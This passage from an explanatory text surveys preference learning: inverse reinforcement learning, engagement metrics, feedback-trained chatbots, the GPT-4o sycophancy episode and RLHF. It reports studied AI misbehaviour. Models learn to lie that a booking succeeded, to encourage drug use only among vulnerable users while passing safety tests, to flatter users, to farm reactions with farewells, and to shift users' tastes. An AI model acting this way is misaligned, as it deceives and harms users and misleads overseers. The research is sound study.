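People often agree about what another person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and they cover which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples: a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and probably doesn't want to be, and moral values matter more than matters of taste. These assumptions seem obvious to people, but a machine that starts from behaviour alone lacks them.

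The assumption that players usually know roughly what they're doing is also a normative assumption, and it is enough to exclude the anti-greedy player. It doesn't distinguish the scenery lover from the player who never saw the tunnel, since both are acting sensibly on what they know. The companion needs a further assumption about how often players miss tunnels to tell these two apart.

Observing a person's thoughts as well as their behaviour might also help, but interpreting those thoughts takes further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a hand of poker in which Alice holds a full house. Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The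 two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether Alice estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would first have to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob.

Every IRL method in use assumes more than the theorems do, because it assumes a particular kind of planner, usually one that makes a few random errors. The theorems therefore don't show that IRL fails in practice. They show that part of the answer comes from the assumption about the planner, and that no amount of data will correct it. This makes it important to know how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred preferences become unreliable.

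### How wrong the behaviour model can be

Skalse and Abate study this for the three behaviour models that most IRL methods use, which are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and *maximal causal entropy*. In the third, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. This describes people who avoid plans that a single slip would ruin, such as a traveller who takes a slower direct train to avoid two tight connections.

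The models differ in how much a known policy reveals about preferences. An optimal player's actions reveal only which option is best, so the log looks the same whether the player values the view from the cliffs slightly more than the time saved by the tunnel or a hundred times more. A Boltzmann-rational player's choice frequencies also reveal the size of the difference. If β = 2 and the player takes the cliffs 88% of the time, the player must value them about 1 unit more than the tunnel, because the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, and dividing that by β gives 1. Frequencies reveal similar information in the causal entropy model, except that the values include the bonus for unpredictability on later steps.

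All three models leave open where the reward comes from. Suppose the cliff road has a gap, and a player who jumps lands safely half the time. The player might get 2 for landing and 0 for falling, or 1 for the thrill of jumping, whether or not they land. Both average 1 per jump, so the two kinds of player behave identically on this road under any of the three models. On a level where only one jump in ten succeeds, the jump is still worth 1 to the thrill-seeker but only 0.2 to the player who wants to land, so a companion that has confused the two may urge the wrong player to jump.

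Skalse and Abate prove that this pattern is general. Under each of the standard models, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the system uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it was learned, but they can give no such guarantee for a new environment. This is a problem for IRL, since handling new levels was one of the main reasons to infer a goal instead of copying behaviour. However, Skalse and Abate cite a finding by Cao and colleagues (2021) that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity. A studio with logs from many different levels is therefore better off than one with a longer log from a single level.

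So far we have assumed that the behaviour model is correct. Skalse and Abate argue that in practice it never will be, because giving a complete account of how wants lead to actions would mean answering most of the main questions of cognitive science. They also cite evidence that human data differ noticeably from data generated with the standard assumptions. They ask which errors in the model lead to large errors in the reward function, and they measure the latter with distances that put an upper limit on how much a person could lose if a system acted on the wrong reward function.

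β affects how quickly the companion becomes confident, but with unlimited data a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. If a programmer assumes β is 2 when it is actually 4, the inferred rewards will be twice as large as the real ones but lead to the same decisions.

Skalse and Abate single out two other errors that are dangerous even when small. One is in the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Suppose a player is indifferent between a coin worth 1 at their feet and a treasure 100 steps away. If a reward keeps 99% of its value per step, the treasure must be worth about 2.7, but if it keeps 98%, the treasure must be worth about 7.5. Changing the assumption by one percentage point nearly triples the inferred value, and the effect grows with distance.

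The other is an error in the assumed consequences of actions. Such an error can be small. The player who hasn't noticed the tunnel may have a map in mind that differs from the companion's by a single path.

### Options that the person never had

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping made it the only one they noticed, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts was nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

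One experiment tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. It used four 20-by-20 grids, each with a goal in one corner and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best walk from a list, and a simulated robot inferred the person's reward function from that walk, using a different list. The researchers sorted the mismatches by whether the best walk was really available to the person and by how the two lists overlapped, and ran 24 trials of each type. They measured regret as the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real list.

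In every type of mismatch the median regret was zero, so the wrong list usually made no difference to what the robot did. When the best walk was on both lists, the average regret was also close to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that errors cancel out, making the expected regret exactly zero, if the person would choose the same walk from either list and each list is equally likely to be the real one. A robot tends to be overconfident when its list is too short and underconfident when its list is too long, and either may help or hurt.

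The bad results came when the best walk was missing from the person's list and the robot's list also left out some of the person's real options. Regret then averaged 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained everything on the person's. In the worst trials, the person had only terrible walks to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other walk on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long walk and plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth. The average calls for caution because a single trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it. But the robot's calculation produces this reversal whenever the chosen option is the worst on its list.

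Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options to make that situation rarer. This wouldn't help the player who doesn't know about the tunnel. Their argument relies on the person having at least two options, so that the robot sees them reject a worse one, but a player who knows only one road has rejected nothing. If the companion's list also includes the cliffs and the tunnel, the road is the slowest option on it, and the companion will infer that a player who wants speed wants to be slow. The experiment also used simulated people and mostly random lists. In a game, the options that players miss are presumably not random, because some tunnels are harder to see than others.

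### Modelling the mistakes

One response is to include likely mistakes in the behaviour model, as the third hypothesis does with ignorance of the tunnel. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these count as $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. Some people foresee such lapses and plan around them.

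An algorithm by Evans and colleagues considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and self-control, and calculates how well each explains a person's walks through a small town. In one test the person takes three walks. The first and third end at a donut shop, and on the second the person reaches a vegetarian café by a long detour that avoids passing a donut shop. A standard model infers that the person prefers donuts, and must treat the second walk as an error. Their algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because someone who wanted donuts would have no reason for the detour.

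Of 50 people asked to judge, 54% agreed with the algorithm that the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is hard to distinguish from an even split, so it supports the algorithm only weakly. It does count against the simple rule that people want whatever they choose most often, since a large share of the judges rejected that conclusion. In another experiment, volunteers who knew nothing about a walker's beliefs often explained a strange route by suggesting that the walker didn't know something, such as that there was a nearer donut shop. People seem to consider ignorance as an explanation without being prompted.

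Evans and colleagues could include these mistakes because they had thought of them beforehand. It would be better to learn a person's biases from data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to a system that learns the planner and the reward together from the same behaviour. Such a system needs more information or a further assumption. It might first learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, as when an experimenter assigns a player a goal, or it might assume that people are close to rational and adjust from there. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases in this way and, according to Skalse and Abate, found serious practical difficulties. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report in *Human irrationality* that the method had very limited benefit over simply assuming Boltzmann rationality, which Shah and colleagues attributed to their neural network being a less reliable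 planner than an exact calculation. The idea may therefore work with better tools than they had in 2019.

Chan and colleagues studied how much an observer could gain from knowing people's biases. They simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, and gave the observer the correct model of each. All but one of the biases had some setting at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. The researchers had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

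Rational people with different preferences may act the same way. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer ended up almost as uncertain as it began. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged normally otherwise, which removed about half of the observer's uncertainty. Random mistakes can also help the observer. A perfect player who values the cliffs more than the tunnel takes them every time, whether the difference is 1 unit or 2. At β = 2, a player takes them 88% of the time if the difference is 1 unit and 98% of the time if it is 2.

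This helps only an observer with the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as merely noisy, its inferences were sometimes worse than its initial guess, made before it saw any behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias was often enough to clearly improve the inferences, even when the assumed strength was wrong. All the people in these experiments were simulated, which Chan and colleagues say was partly necessary because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer.

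Another response is to choose decisions that reveal more about preferences. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider someone who must make a yes-or-no decision without knowing all the facts. Suppose the player commands the castle gate and sees a rider approaching who may be an enemy. Let c be the cost of shutting out a friend and 1 − c the cost of letting in an enemy. If q is the probability that the rider is an enemy, shutting the gate costs (1 − q) × c on average and leaving it open costs q × (1 − c). Shutting it is better when q is greater than c. The companion can therefore infer the player's priorities by finding the value of q at which the player starts to shut the gate.

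If every rider carried a clear flag, all players would shut out enemies and admit friends, and the log would show nothing about c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can learn c from decisions like these, however many there are. With uncertain riders, the number of decisions needed is at most

log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

where ε is the error that the observer will accept in c, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error, and p measures how often the player faces cases close to their own threshold. If all levels of suspicion are equally common, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

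The method can even handle some people who decide badly. If the companion knows that the player judges riders only by their armour and ignores their horses, the same formula applies. If the companion doesn't know what the player ignores, it can still find c, but it needs to see many more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than a mistake. That normative assumption, which few people would dispute, rules out a player who wants enemies in the castle. They also assume that the player minimises average loss and that the companion knows how likely each kind of rider is to be an enemy. Real people often don't minimise average loss, as Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge. Even so, a game designer can learn more about players from a few hard choices than from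 many easy ones.

### Using someone's mistakes against them

A companion that knows how a player goes wrong can use this knowledge to infer what the player wants, but also to get the player to do something else. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as its story, and five that work on the user's irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. A close match on either set makes the user more likely to watch to the end, but only a match on preferences benefits the user. The simulation measures this benefit relative to doing something else with the time, which scores zero.

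A recommender that knew everything about the user and aimed for completed videos got 77% of videos watched to the end and left the user at about −2.4. A recommender that picked the video best suited to the user's preferences got only about 46% watched to the end but left the user at about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas, so these numbers illustrate how the harm could arise but don't measure its size on any real service.

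They conclude that knowing people's irrationalities makes a system more dangerous than knowing their values, and that systems should learn values directly where possible. Their simulation suggests that this would give limited protection. A recommender that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, but it learned the user's weaknesses from what they watched, and its results drifted towards those of the recommender that knew everything. The recommender's goal had a more lasting effect than its initial knowledge.

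A system can still be dangerous when it has correctly inferred what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the person pursues their goal imperfectly, a system that tries to maximise what they want can score higher by taking over their decisions than by letting them decide. For example, a game companion that correctly believes the player wants to reach the castle, and knows they can't pass a treasure chest without stopping, has a reason to steer them away from every chest on the road. They say the main problem is that their mathematics doesn't yet have a term for self-determination, so nothing in the calculation counts against taking over.

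## Learning from clicks, reactions and other signals of live users

Suppose the studio releases its adventure game and gives players a heart button, so that they can react to anything the companion does. The studio now receives data from everyone who plays and can keep changing the companion in response. Recommenders have worked this way for years, and some chat assistants now do too. The process is a loop:

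1. The service logs a signal that is cheap to collect, such as a click, a thumbs-up or the time someone spends on a video.
2. Engineers train a model to predict that signal from the situation and from what the service showed or wrote.
3. They change the service so that the predicted signal goes up. A recommender can simply sort items by predicted score, while a chat assistant needs further training.
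4. People use the changed service, and their reactions become the next round of data.

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of *engagement*, meaning signs of active use such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

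The taxi records and the recorded Mario games existed before any algorithm learned from them, so the algorithm couldn't affect them. In a live service, the system influences the data it will learn from next. Any change that raises the signal counts as an improvement, even if it doesn't give people more of what they want.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform whose only aim is its users' happiness can still make them worse off if it treats engagement as a measure of happiness. People who regret the hours they spend on social media often blame the platforms' need for advertising revenue, but this harm can occur even when a platform has no such motive. A platform that makes this mistake is like a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who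 emptied it was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

In their model, two selves share one user, who looks at items one after another. The reflective self gets a value of v from each item on average until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The impulsive self only reacts to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to it so strongly that the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. When the reflective self has had enough, the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This gives

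average items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the part with p covers the items that came afterwards. Satisfaction here means the reflective self's satisfaction. If it would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and let the platform try more and more moreish content:

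| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | None, because the user quits | 0 |

The platform's data shows sessions tripling in length, and then the user leaves without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness, the content that maximizes engagement always gives the user exactly zero satisfaction.

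Longer sessions can also reflect greater satisfaction. Suppose another platform has p = 0.5 and q = 0.75. Its content is less moreish but holds the reflective self's interest for longer. Its sessions also average five items, but satisfaction is 7, compared with 1 on the platform with p = 0.75 and q = 0.5. Swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged, so no amount of data on session lengths can identify satisfaction.

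Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after sessions of different lengths. In their model, after a ten-item session, users of the more moreish platform would report an average satisfaction of about −1.5, and users of the other platform about 14.5. A small survey could therefore reveal a difference in satisfaction that even a huge log of session lengths can't, provided that people answer reflectively.

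In the model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising satisfaction if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. But engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos can keep people watching when one short video would have taught them the same thing. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It contains no data, so it can't show whether the content on any real platform is more like potato chips or salad.

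### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Milli and colleagues collected such data from outside the company. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

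Comparing the ranked list with a chronological one helps separate the effect of the ranking from people's own choices. If someone follows angry accounts, both lists will contain angry posts, and only the difference between the lists is due to the algorithm.

Participants rated the tweets in the engagement ranking slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The political tweets that the algorithm picked expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier. Across the whole ranking, tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

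Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and ranking political tweets by engagement favoured those people said they wanted less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. This is presumably partly because angry replies count as engagement just as friendly ones do.

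Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers seem to have objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side, so ranking by stated preference might narrow what people see. The test could only re-sort a small set of tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so a real platform with more to choose from might do better.

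The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered the algorithm only as it was in early 2023. The chronological list also partly depended on the algorithm, since people often find accounts to follow through the ranked timeline.

### Training a chat assistant on hearts

Developers usually train chat assistants on the judgements of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that these judgements reflect priorities that researchers wrote down, while real users have their own goals and circumstances. When someone asks for help with a difficult letter, an annotator can only guess whether the answer gave that person the help they needed.

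Han and colleagues used "love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot, as a signal. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up and thumbs-down because hearts were more closely related to whether new users came back. When a new user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

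Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. To get enough examples of replies with hearts, the researchers built a training set of 1 million replies, 10% of which had one. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. When they gave it one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

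They then tested whether the reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They had it score the replies of ten versions to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts when users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to get hearts, so this result doesn't show that the scores would stay reliable once a model was trained to raise them.

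To test that, the researchers trained three versions of a chatbot, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, with each quality scored by a reward model trained on annotators' judgements. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
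|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since hearts are so rare, a 28% increase means going from about 1,000 per million prompts to about 1,280. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person may send many.

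Han and colleagues write that the trained models received more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is generous to the version with 28% more hearts, because its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Safety violations rose by more than one percentage point at both weights. The researchers had noticed that users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. They tried removing such cases from the training data, but this made little difference. They therefore relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

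Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also started saying goodbye too often. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, so training favoured farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

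The reward model correctly predicted that these replies would get more hearts. The mistake was assuming that a heart still meant satisfaction once the chatbot was trained to get hearts. Before then, the assumption was reasonable because people who enjoyed a conversation were more likely to leave a heart and to return. But a chatbot can get more hearts by ending conversations warmly, and this gives users no new reason to return. Han and colleagues leave training on retention or trust to future work. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, since a farewell would then increase the reward only when the user was ready to leave.

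A user's next message contains more information than a heart reaction, because the user can point out that the answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) observes that language models often correct themselves well after seeing such a message. Its method uses the model's behaviour after seeing the follow-up to improve the answers it gives without one, so nobody has to label anything. Training on real conversations from the WildChat dataset improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without reducing other abilities. These tests don't measure whether the users would have been happier with the new answers.

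If *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is right, developers can't replace users with another language model acting as judge. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning selectively from different kinds of feedback, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small model improves by learning from users after deployment and when it gets worse.

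### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chat assistant ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and described what had happened in two posts.

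OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. OpenAI adds up several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

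The thumbs data may have been only one of several causes of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but its early assessment was that each "may have played a part" when combined. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases it in general. OpenAI's posts include no measurements separating these effects.

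OpenAI had tested the update before release. The model did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they share a weakness with the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in both the trials and the training.

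The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results from users and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its approval process and allow behaviour problems to block a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models early. These steps add other sources of evidence while keeping users' feedback, which is sensible because problems in real use led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

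### Users whose feedback can be gamed

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people saw it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether training could produce harmful behaviour that only a few users would see. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model further to make replies that received a thumbs-up more likely and those that received a thumbs-down less likely.

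"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes experiments that began with users who all rewarded bad behaviour in some way. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to give it. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model almost never showed it in these two settings.

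Most people who talk to a chatbot about a drug problem probably don't want to be encouraged to take more. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from background information, gave them harmful encouragement, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The reward favours a model that encourages drug use only with the 2% of users who would approve. Encouraging it in every conversation would score badly because the other 98% would object, while never encouraging it would lose the approval of the 2%. The background information hinted that these vulnerable users were gullible, but Williams and colleagues found the same result when they removed that hint. A chat assistant that remembers earlier conversations would have plenty of similar background information about its users.

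Standard tests barely detected the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training, because those tests didn't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

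Williams and colleagues got better but mixed results by using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data before each round. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to catch, and would be harder for a user to notice.

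All of the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies, so the experiments can't show how many real people would do the same. In the therapy setting, a small minority of such users was enough to make the Llama model more harmful. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on such feedback, though all of these models are small by current standards.

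The experiments also suggest a reason to prefer annotators, despite Meta's argument for users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas with users it can learn what works on a particular person. Annotators can still be misled. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models trained on human feedback learned to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

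### Preferences that the system changes

A service can also get a better signal by changing what people want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender whose users' tastes shifted depending on what it showed them. The users chose items by the Boltzmann formula, and those with certain tastes had a higher β. Their choices were more predictable, which made it easier for the recommender to keep them engaged.

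One version of the recommender tried only to engage users at the next step. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence, and it moved users' tastes much further, until most of them wanted nearly the same thing. Whether it served them well depends on which tastes count:

| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | Value of the same items, by initial tastes |
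|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Whole sequence, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender scored best on the measure a company would see, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. Planning only one step ahead reduced the shift in users' tastes but didn't prevent it.

The last row comes from a recommender that was also penalised for choosing items that wouldn't have suited users' initial tastes, or the tastes they would have developed if shown items at random. It got somewhat less engagement but scored much higher when judged by users' initial tastes. A real company can't look up anyone's tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of how users change, using only the items shown and the choices made. A penalised recommender trained on users simulated by this model scored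 5.61 by the initial tastes, close to the 6.21 achieved with access to the true tastes.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward changing people's tastes, and in 2022 they noted that nobody had measured how often this happens in practice. The evidence from real platforms is mixed. Milli and colleagues found that tweets affected how readers felt about the other political side immediately afterwards. But they also cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility to the other side up to three months later. That study couldn't detect slower effects, such as people writing angrier posts because the ranking rewards such posts.

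If a system does change people, someone has to decide which of their preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Scored by his preferences at the time, the first such recommendation gets −100 and each later one gets +100. A system that adds up these scores over more than two steps gets the highest total by converting him.

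Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and give him no chance to change his mind. Similarly, if a patient approves of some unhealthy habits of thought when a therapy chatbot learns their preferences, the chatbot may go on encouraging those habits, even if the patient would later have questioned them.

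The scores don't show whether changing Bob is wrong. Suppose they were the same, but he disliked opera at first and came to love it after a few recommendations. Many people would say the recommender had done him a favour. The 2024 paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve, and finds that each one either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

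## Learning from curated examples and comparisons

A studio that doubts its heart button can pay people to judge the companion instead. The studio then chooses the judges, the situations they look at and what counts as good behaviour. The standard method for chat assistants is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and train a policy to score well on it. OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT from GPT-3, a language model that had only learned to continue text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in enough detail to show who made which decision.

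### From prompts to a trained policy

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on a test page, and none came from customers' finished products. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal details, and took at most 200 prompts from each customer. More than 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI had admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the prompts showed only what a small, early group wanted to try.

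The researchers then wrote guidelines for about 40 contractors. During training, contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request could be harmful. The finished model, InstructGPT, usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3. Contractors also had to favour answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unknown factors to predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the guideline caused this kind of hedging.

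OpenAI chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a test task. This screens out careless people, but also careful people who disagree with the researchers. The contractors hadn't written the prompts and couldn't see where an answer would be used, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, which were answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. This is behaviour cloning with text in place of game moves. A demonstration shows one acceptable answer, but not which other answers would have been nearly as good or what would have made an answer bad.

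AI systems can also learn from comparisons between answers. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, mostly from the model trained on demonstrations. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers knew which options each contractor had seen, whereas a studio reading a gameplay log does not know which options a player saw. But contractors could rank only the answers they were given, which might not have included the one the customer needed.

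The next step turns the rankings into scores. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the *Bradley–Terry* formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. If the model scores A two points above B, the penalty is 0.13 when the contractor chose A and 2.13 when the contractor chose B, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so OpenAI could set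 the average score of the contractors' demonstrations to 0.

Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons it was trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time, so it did about as well as another contractor would have. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, and from a single label the reward model can't distinguish a slip from a real difference of opinion.

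In the last step, the policy answers another 31,000 prompts and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers. To keep the policy from straying too far, the researchers trained it on

score of the answer − weight × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

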